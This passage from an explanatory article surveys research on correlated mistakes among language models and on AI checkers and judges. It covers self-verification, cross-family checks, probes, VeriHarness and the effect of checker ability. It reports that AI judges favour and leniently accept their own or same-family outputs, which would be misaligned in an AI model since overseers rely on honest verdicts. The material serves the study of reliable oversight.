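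When Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers, it accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple choice, with 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. If each model was about as accurate in free text as on multiple choice, the judge accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least about a third of Llama's.

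The experiment does not show that similarity causes the generous scores. Goel and colleagues note that testing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is an open problem.

### Learning from a different model

When a model's verdicts are used to train another model, the similarity between the two matters too. Goel and colleagues studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from the labels. For each of 15 language tasks, they trained four small models on correct answers, then paired them with three larger models. Learning from the small models' labels raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' average of 79.2%.

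The gain was greater where the teacher and student had been less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 once the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Similarity also varied much more from task to task than from pair to pair, so the finding is better evidence about which tasks benefit than about which teacher to choose. Goel and colleagues had dropped three weaker teachers after those teachers' labels made students worse on some tasks.

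The same study found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band, leaving out pairs from the same developer. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on two benchmarks, including in each of the 14 academic subjects that one of them covers. It also rose when the researchers counted only top answers. Jensen–Shannon distance, a general measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, showed no clear trend, but it doesn't adjust for accuracy.

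This agrees with the accuracy effect that Kim and colleagues found. The two results are not fully independent, because both rely partly on the same leaderboard.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models can learn the same falsehoods. The evidence that this causes shared mistakes is mostly indirect. Goel and colleagues compared two versions of Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute. One is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and the other uses a design called Mamba. Among base models, which have learned only to continue text, the two Falcons had a CAPA of 0.062. The Falcon transformer had a CAPA of 0.042 with Llama and 0.024 with Mistral, which are also transformers. The two Falcons were therefore more alike than the transformers from different developers, which suggests that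 training data matters more than architecture. But the comparison relies on a single model family, and all the values are close to zero.

Similar training methods seem to add to the overlap. After the first stage of training, most developers use *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies. In the instruction-tuned versions, the Falcon transformer's CAPA was 0.173 with Llama and 0.158 with Mistral, both higher than the 0.111 between the two Falcons. Similarity also rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar sets of examples. But some of the increase may be an artefact of the measure. Even identical models have a low full CAPA when they spread their probability over several options, and instruction tuning often makes models more confident.

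Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and the weak-to-strong experiment suggests how errors could spread this way. On test questions that a larger model answered correctly after training on true labels, the same model trained on a small model's labels instead was wrong about 3% of the time when the small model was right, and 28% of the time when the small model was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer. Some of the difference must be due to difficulty, since the questions the small model gets wrong are harder on average, but a gap this large is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this copying occurs among commercial models, because developers seldom publish what they trained on.

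### Similar models or hard questions

The baselines that Kim and Goel used treat every question as equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, a mixture of easy and hard inputs is enough to make independent programs fail together. The same could be true of exam questions, in which case the correlations would reveal little about the models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the same two leaderboards. (Garg was also one of Kim's co-authors.) They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

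$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ sets how easy the question is, $a_i$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The researchers subtracted this prediction from each actual result and measured how the differences correlated for each pair of models. When they gave all questions the same difficulty, the correlations were strongly positive. When they estimated each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

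A second experiment complicates this apparent evidence that the models' errors are independent. Jo and colleagues repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which should resemble each other, and found almost no correlation. A correlation appeared as they added models from other developers. With only OpenAI's models, a question counts as hard if those models fail it, so the method treats a shared weakness as difficulty. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of difficulty and ability can fit any pattern of shared errors while treating the errors as independent.

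A remaining correlation near zero can therefore mean that the models are independent or that the whole sample shares the same weaknesses. Jo and colleagues could not tell which was true for HELM. On Hugging Face, the models clustered more by developer and origin than by their strengths in different subjects, and they concluded that some of the similarity is real.

Zinner (2026) found a similar result across 395 models and 27,842 questions in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, an analysis for the website Future Shock. The median CAPA was 0.498, and the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough questions in common to be included. Zinner then gave ten models 1,500 new questions and found that a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained after the adjustment.

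Kohli (2026) reaches a very different answer in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, finding that difficulty explains little of the models' tendency to make the same mistakes. Nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, on items that 100 people had already labelled. Kohli measured difficulty by how much those people disagreed. The models' majority vote was 22 points less accurate than independent votes would have been. Difficulty explained just 6.8% of that shortfall when items were divided into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% when they were divided into ten. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.06 after shuffling, compared with 0.39 in the real data.

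These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies define "difficulty" differently. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests models on everyday questions that contain a trap, such as a missing prerequisite. Suppose nearly all people avoid one of these traps but nearly all models fall into it. Item response theory would class the question as hard, because most models in the sample failed it. Kohli's method would class it as easy, because people agree on the answer, and would count the models' failures as correlated error. The item response results are therefore consistent with today's models sharing many weaknesses that people don't have.

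Goel and colleagues grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly, and found about the same CAPA in every group, with a slight increase for the hardest. This is fair evidence that difficulty isn't the reason similarity rises with capability, but their check too defines difficulty by the models' own failures.

The cause of shared errors makes no difference to how many get past a check. In the example illustrating Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, the excess joint failures came entirely from the hard half of the inputs. Adjusting perfectly for difficulty would reduce the correlation in that example to zero, but the joint failures would still happen.

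The best way to reduce shared errors depends on their cause. If two models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same examples, a checker with different training should catch more. But if the question is hard for every current model, replacing the checker with another of equal ability will achieve little, though a more capable checker, a test or a person might help. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor support for buying a checker from another company. Taken at face value, they mean that the choice between equally able checkers hardly matters once difficulty is accounted for.

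### Newer models

The leaderboard studies cover older models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of benchmarks that the best models had almost solved and 0.38 on a harder one. Chen cautions that nearly solved benchmarks inflate the correlation.

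Chen's work also suggests that multiple-choice tests can hide shared failure. Each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free-text answers, all the models failed the same 10. A model that does not know the answer will sometimes guess it from the options, and among dozens of models at least one is likely to guess correctly. In a larger test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems without options, all the models failed the same 17. These counts include any question that every model got wrong, even if their wrong answers differed.

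*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examines whether models' wrong answers match. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67%. Randomly reshuffling the answers, which accounts for any habit of picking a particular letter, gave a match rate of 31%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 also matched GPT-4.1 more often than chance, but the comparison used only 12 questions and the result was not statistically significant. Both models had high confidence in most of the shared wrong answers, so checking for low confidence scores would not have caught those errors.

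*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* measured the raw rate at which pairs of models failed the same trap questions. The five pairs that failed together most often all came from a group of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the pairs that did so least often. Models that fail more often will fail together more often even if their errors are independent, so these results are weak evidence against the trend towards more similar mistakes.

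A comparison of two models with equal accuracy avoids this problem. *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark for work with financial documents, compares Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, which were among the best models available in autumn 2026. Each misclassified 35 of 483 passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. They shared 27, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.75.

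If Claude and GPT worked separately and a program compared their answers, the comparison would be certain to expose only 8 of each model's 35 errors. It would expose more if the models sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same passage, but the count doesn't record whether they did. Only two of the 483 passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so of the 27 that both Claude and GPT got wrong, at least 25 were classified correctly by at least one other model. Some passages may still be ambiguous.

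## Checking by the same model and by a different one

When a model checks its own answer, the checker has learned every falsehood that the generator learned, so it should be the worst possible choice. Much of the evidence supports this, but in several recent experiments a model caught its own errors after researchers changed what it could read or what question it had to answer.

### Thirty-seven models as checkers

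Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with checks by other models from the same family and from different families. They used nine benchmarks and 37 downloadable models, which ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They generated the puzzles for three of the benchmarks: Sudoku grids with twelve empty cells, small logic formulas, and products of 4×4 matrices. The other six test mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. The prompt described the checker as a teacher and every answer as a student's. When a model checked its own work, the prompt therefore included neither the conversation that produced the answer nor the name of the model that wrote it.

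The main comparison covers the 21 models that had received further training after learning to continue text. Verifier gains were largest when models checked answers from other families and smallest when they checked their own. Models that solved problems more accurately were no better at improving their own answers. When they checked themselves or models from the same family, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than less accurate models did, but when they checked other families they accepted a slightly smaller share. Their verdicts still tended to be more accurate overall in all three settings, so a developer who looked only at verdict accuracy would miss the problem.

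Calculating verifier gain requires only one round of verdicts, so comparing checkers this way takes little compute. Lu and colleagues tested its forecasts on 144 pairings of just twelve of their 21 models, the three smallest from each of four families. None had more than 14 billion parameters, so the evidence for the forecasts covers only small models.

The researchers also measured how similar the same twelve models' solutions were. They converted each written solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated how close each pair of models' solutions were on average. The more similar the two models' solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, both in the 24 pairs within families and in the 108 pairs across them. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but the gains within families were too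 small to show a clear trend.

Some of the advantage of cross-family checks may come from the generators rather than the checkers. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is strong, but the other families include many weak generators, and verifier gain can never exceed the generator's error rate. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones adds 26 points to the accuracy of a generator that is right half the time, but fewer than 7 to that of one that is right 90% of the time. The generator also affects the false acceptance rate, because a strong model's errors are mostly on hard questions, where any checker of similar ability would struggle, while a weak model also fails on easy ones.

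Lu and colleagues averaged over all the generators in each setting, so their figures do not separate the effect of family from the effect of the generator's strength. The generator's strength explains less of the difference between within-family and cross-family checks, since the largest model in a family checks only smaller models within it, which make more errors for it to find. The family categories also overlap, because the study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the outputs of its R1 model. Family probably has a real effect, but these averages don't show how large it is.

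Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the generator. If a model has the wrong date for a battle, rereading its answer gives it no new way to find the error.

### Models that already recheck their work

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching right answers and usually teaches it to write out long reasoning first. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after such training. The training raised the models' accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification. Both became better at checking answers from other model families, especially Qwen3.

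To explain this, the researchers searched the models' working for self-checking phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 100 first drafts and can recognise 20 of them on rereading. If it rereads and corrects each draft before answering, only the other 10 errors remain, and another pass by the same model will find almost none of them. The model can still be useful for checking a different model's answers, which may contain errors that it can recognise.

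The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A model that writes "wait" does not necessarily go on to find a mistake, and the four families differ in much more than their habit of rechecking. Still, leading models now generally reason at length before they answer, so the Qwen3 and DeepSeek results are a better guide to them than the older families' modest success at checking themselves.

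### Favouring familiar text

A model's leniency towards its own answers may come partly from a preference for its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that leading models of the time could recognise their own outputs and rated them above others. According to the summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the bias was stronger where recognition was stronger, and extra training increased both. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found judges also favoured outputs from their own model family, even after an adjustment for quality.

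A model may score its own answer above a rival's because it is biased or because its answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's true quality. If a judge gives its own answer 9 and a rival's 6, a simple comparison shows a three-point preference, but the paper's measure shows no bias if the gold judgment of the judge's answer is also 9. The paper finds that the style of the text and the judge's later training data both influence self-preference.

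Stricter marking instructions do not remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges that marked each response against specific criteria still favoured their own. The study measures the bias as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning self-preference. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own. Familiar wording explained only part of the bias. Among the texts that judges found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programs but 1.03 for answers to health questions.

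Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result by having judges score selections that models had made instead of text they had generated. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabelled. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

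The two findings are consistent if a judge needs some clue to who wrote an answer. A program or an essay shows its author's habits, so a judge can recognise it without a label, while a selection from given options reveals little about who made it. Removing the names is therefore worthwhile and easy, but it will not fully hide who wrote a long answer.

Lu and colleagues presented every answer as a student's, so labels cannot explain the leniency they found. Their checkers may have responded to familiar style. Or the checkers may have accepted wrong reasoning for the same reason the generator produced it, in which case hiding the author wouldn't help.

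### Mistakes that repeat

Asking a model the same question several times exposes some of its errors, when its answers differ. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this method misses. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled fifteen more with some randomness. If all sixteen meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted this as a *self-consistent error*.

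In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. Not all of these errors are permanent. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all of fifteen draws nearly half the time, and more draws might produce a different answer.

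The table shows how well four methods told right answers from wrong ones when Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
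| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a probe of Qwen2.5-14B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The failure in the first row follows almost by definition, because a method that looks for disagreement between samples can't find errors they all share. The second row is more informative, because there the model judged its own answer and did only a little better than guessing on errors it always makes.

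The last two rows use *probes*, small programs that learn to predict whether an answer is wrong. A probe makes its prediction from a model's internal states, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it reads text. For the bottom row, Tan and colleagues also gave the question and Llama's answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's internal states, without requiring it to give a verdict in words.

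The method works because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure understates how many errors the two models share, because it excludes questions on which Llama gave the wrong answer most of the time but not every time.

When Qwen2.5-7B was the generator, a probe of its own states scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second model gave these scores:

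| | About 3 billion parameters | About 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Second model from the Qwen family | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| Second model from the Llama family | 0.845 | 0.879 |

Changing the model family added about one hundredth, and using a much larger model added more than three hundredths. So even for errors that a model makes every time, a large model from the same family helped more than a small model from another company. Probes also have practical limits. They need access to a model's internal states, which the companies that sell leading models do not normally give to customers, and training them requires answers already marked right or wrong.

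### When a model's own verdict is useful

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked when self-verification justifies the extra computation of a second pass. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Phalod compared this estimate with two confidence scores that are available without a second pass. One score averages the probability the model gives to the words of its chosen option, and the other uses the total for the whole option.

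For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest Qwen model in the test, the AUROC values were:

| | Own verdict | Average word probability | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult school science | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Getting the model's own verdict on its answers takes a second pass, which was worthwhile for the science questions but not for the misconceptions. Suppose the model answers only when it is most confident, and the user will tolerate errors in 10% of the answers given. On the science questions, the model could answer 46% using its own verdict and 33% using the total probability, which needs no second pass. On the misconceptions, it could answer 0.3% using its own verdict and 12% using the total probability.

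One would expect this if a model can notice a slip in reasoning but not a falsehood it has learned. Phalod warns that the two benchmarks differ in several other ways. One much smaller model, TinyLlama, scored 0.36 on the misconceptions, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. That result is weak evidence about capable models, since TinyLlama got only 28% of the four-option science questions right, close to guessing. The models also answered without writing out any reasoning first.

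### Changing the session and the question

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) measured how much a fresh session helps when Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own code, tutorials and scripts, which contained the planted errors described earlier. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. A single review scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%.

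The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over a single review. Song withdrew that claim after an audit, because the records of one set of same-session reviews could not be verified and the fresh session had ranked first in only one of three runs. The remaining, narrower result is that if a developer wants a second review, it should happen in a new session.

A study by Tsui (2026), cited by Song, gives stronger evidence that a model treats an error differently when the error is in its own output. The study tested 14 models without reasoning training and found an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. A blind spot here means that a model leaves an error in its own output but corrects the identical error in text that came from outside. The weights and the errors were the same in both cases, so only the presentation could have made the difference.

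Earlier work on an unrelated problem can also affect a check. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) compared how a model checked a solution with and without an earlier exchange in which it had found and repaired an error in a different solution. The model was more lenient after the earlier exchange. A system that checks and repairs a long list of answers should therefore start a new session for each one.

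A model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft before solving the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it did much worse than when it worked without one. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered, and in a few cases they did better than they had without a draft. For models like GPT-OSS-20B, hiding the draft until the checker has solved the problem is safer than telling it to ignore the mistakes.

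The wording of the prompt can affect the results more than using a fresh session does. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice a missing step in an argument. They detected 31% of the omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when given a list of error types to look for. In both cases they raised false alarms on 20% of sound arguments. A prompt about omissions alone raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. If 100 of 1,000 arguments lack a step, this prompt finds 11 more of them than the prompt with the list, but wrongly flags 270 more sound arguments. The wording made little difference for contradictions and invented facts, probably because these are visible in the text and an omission is not.

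### Ten attempts and the source files

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, make the fullest case for same-model checking. They consider a developer whose generator is already the strongest model available, so no stronger checker exists. Their system, VeriHarness, keeps the model fixed and improves the rest of the system around it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at office tasks involving reports, spreadsheets and code. Each model then checked its own attempts, with access to the tasks' source files but not to an answer key. The researchers examined 1,692 separate claims from Opus's attempts at one benchmark, which covers banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those were wrong. For the other 775, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. On these disputed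 claims, a checker that could tell which answer was right would therefore do far better than a vote.

VeriHarness divides the check among three sessions. One looks for evidence to settle claims on which the attempts disagree. Another looks for mistakes that all the attempts share. A final session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and edits it.

In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and one takes 120 million from the final version. All three give the currency as dollars. The session that settles disagreements finds that the final report replaced the draft. The session that looks for shared mistakes finds that the source figures are in euros. Both sessions can use a library of 18 "skills", which are short written procedures for common failures. One is to check that a growth rate covers the years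 in its label.

The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model reads and scores all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Same model scores them with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and editing | 53.4 | 56.1 |
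| Best attempt, chosen with the grader's scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Reading ten attempts and picking one added at most one point. Access to the files raised the total gain to about two points, and adding the procedure and skills roughly doubled that. Removing the skills from the full system lowered its score by just over two points. Merging the two investigations into one session lowered it by only 0.8 points, so knowing what to check mattered more than separating the sessions.

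On tasks where the ten attempts gave different answers, the attempt that VeriHarness chose scored 6.1 points above the average attempt, compared with 0.6 points where all ten agreed. The session that looked for shared mistakes never rejected a correct claim that all the attempts shared, but it missed many errors. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed the error in a later step. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues described are also a problem for VeriHarness, even with the source files open.

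The skills are a way around this, and the model can write them itself. Zhang and colleagues showed Opus the tasks it had failed, with the grader's verdicts, and let it propose new procedures. The resulting library raised scores on unseen tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, compared with having no skills. Libraries from both benchmarks came to include a warning that a recalculation matching all the attempts does not confirm them. The model's weights never changed, but the grader's verdicts gave it knowledge it did not have by itself.

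Language models did some of the grading, and Opus graded one of the benchmarks on which it was also the generator, so self-preference could have affected some scores. On the spreadsheet benchmark, however, a program did the grading by comparing cells with a reference workbook. VeriHarness still gained 4.9 points there with Gemini and 4.2 with Opus, and grader bias cannot explain those gains.

Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and editing the chosen attempt cost about three times as much. Generating the attempts cost more, at over $100,000 for about 26,000, or roughly $40 for each set of ten. VeriHarness is therefore economical mainly for developers who already run a task many times.

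### New evidence or a new model

Song used the same planted errors to compare changing the session with changing the model. Overlap was the share of errors found by either review that both reviews found. It averaged 52% between two fresh reviews by Claude and 60% between a fresh review and one in the original session, so moving to a new session hardly changed which errors Claude found. Claude's overlap was lower with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 46%, and with Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 37%.

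A fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The comparison also used Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

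These results differ from those of VeriHarness, where changing the context helped a good deal, because the new contexts contained different things. VeriHarness added other attempts, source files and procedures for finding particular mistakes, any of which can contradict the model's first answer. Song's fresh session only removed the conversation, so Claude judged the same text with the same knowledge. Removing the conversation may stop the model from defending what it wrote, but it adds nothing that could contradict the first answer.

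The same model can provide an independent check when the evidence exists outside the model. If a report quotes the wrong revenue figure, the model that wrote it can open the accounts and find the right one. But if the model learned a false date in training and has nowhere to look it up, a new session will have the same false date in its weights. A model with different training is then one of the few remaining ways to find the error, provided it did not learn the same date.

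Context also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had models predict what their own programs would output on sample tests, then use the predictions to fix mistakes. With this method, Qwen3-32B, which had no special training for it, solved 38.5% of the competition problems on one benchmark, down from 58.6%. Its predictions were often wrong, and it tended to ignore them.

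The researchers then trained CWM, a model from Meta, to follow programs step by step. On a different benchmark, the trained model solved 63.2% of problems when it checked its own solutions, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve them. Actually running the sample tests raised this to 65.3%. The same model still wrote and checked the solutions, but because it had learned to follow programs, its check differed from its first attempt.

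Zhang and colleagues did not test a second model inside VeriHarness, so their results do not show that a model should check itself when an equally capable alternative is available. A different model could read the same files, compare the same attempts and follow the same procedures. It might also look at the later steps that the generator's model overlooked.

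## Why the checker needs comparable ability, and when it does not

A different model is useful as a checker only if it can recognise the generator's mistakes. Developers often use the strongest model available, assuming that the best solver is also the best checker. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption holds on average but fails in several common situations.

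### Fifteen models checking one another

The study used 14 downloadable models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each served as both generator and checker on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The share of correct attempts measured a model's ability, and the average share across models measured how easy a problem was. The checkers then judged eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. They reasoned in writing before marking each answer correct or incorrect.

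Checkers accepted right answers more reliably on easy problems, but how often they caught wrong answers was not clearly related to difficulty. Their written reasoning suggests this is because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a right answer when their own solution is wrong.

In one of the problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a colour from the six in his bag, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and marked Qwen's answer wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a solving mistake of this kind. That figure is approximate because a language model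 did the counting, and more than half of the wrongful rejections remain unexplained.

A checker that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues scored checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A coin toss scores 50%, but on hard reasoning questions the checkers scored below that. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer. If wrong choices are random, it also accepts half of the wrong answers, because they match its own, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, it would accept only a ninth of the wrong answers and score 44%.

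### Stronger generators make less visible mistakes

The generator's ability mattered most for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of right answers from both, its approval would roughly triple the odds that an answer from Llama-3.1-8B was right, but raise the odds for an answer from Qwen3-32B by only 14%.

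Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so the drop does not arise just because a strong model's errors are mostly on hard questions. Similarity between the two Qwen models, both made by Alibaba, may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same decline.

Weaker and stronger models seem to make different kinds of errors. One problem asks for the probability that two people, each choosing at random from the first six primes, pick numbers with an even sum. The answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added them all together, including the odd sums, and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o missed the case where both people choose 2, but made no other mistakes and reached 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted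 that solution, even though it solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in almost 99,000 wrong answers. Contradictions, arithmetic errors and missing final answers became rarer as the generators improved. A checker that can solve a problem can therefore still be misled by a well-written wrong solution, as Qwen3-8B was with the question about divisors.

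### What the checker's own ability adds

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better checkers, and the relationship was nearly linear. This relationship looked different when the researchers separated problems by difficulty. The table gives approximate values for Qwen3-32B and a smaller or older model on mathematics problems.

| Average share of attempts that solve the problem | Share the two models solve | Their balanced accuracy as checkers |
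|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | 60% and 40% | 70% and 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | 80% and 50% | 75% and 70% |
| 90–100% (very easy) | Nearly 100% for both | 10 points apart |

On hard problems, even the best solver in the study failed too often for its extra ability to improve its checking. On very easy problems, both models can find the answer, so any difference in their checking must come from something else, such as noticing a subtle error in another model's reasoning. Solving ability best predicted checking ability on medium problems, but even there, solving 30 percentage points more of the problems made a model only about 5 points better at checking.

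A developer choosing between checkers should therefore test how well each one checks answers. Zhou and colleagues did this by measuring balanced accuracy on half of their problems. When two checkers scored about the same, the cheaper one filtered answers to the other half nearly as well as the more expensive one.

The models in this study are old, but the main patterns also appeared with the larger Qwen3-235B and with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. The reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which the other models had not done consistently, but they too caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger. The patterns also persisted when a checker was told to solve the problem first.

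### When a small checker matches a large one

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers, and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the generator's answers overall. The small model's gain was close to GPT-4o's on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, and when the generator was strong.

Where the 7B checker matched GPT-4o, neither helped much. On easy problems most answers were already right, and on the hardest ones neither model could reliably tell right from wrong. With a strong generator, both missed most of the errors, and the gain never exceeded about 10 points. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest generator, both accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than the 7B model. A developer who finds that a cheap checker matches an expensive one should therefore ask whether either is worth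 running. GPT-4o was clearly better on problems that were hard but not among the hardest.

A strong checker was most useful with a weak or middling generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. This benefit requires a checker more capable than the generator, so a developer whose generator is already the best model available cannot get it.

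### Judging a model that is better than the judge

Developers also use a checker's verdicts to estimate how accurate a new model is overall. The checker's mistakes can bias this estimate, so that weak models are overrated and strong ones underrated. One remedy is to have experts mark a small random sample of the answers, measure the checker's bias on that sample, and subtract that bias from the estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much expert marking this can save.

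Suppose experts mark $n$ answers, and the judge marks those and a much larger number, $N$, of others. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The corrected estimate is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \underbrace{\text{average judge score}}_{N\text{ answers}} + \underbrace{\text{average of (expert score} - \text{judge score)}}_{n\text{ answers}}$$

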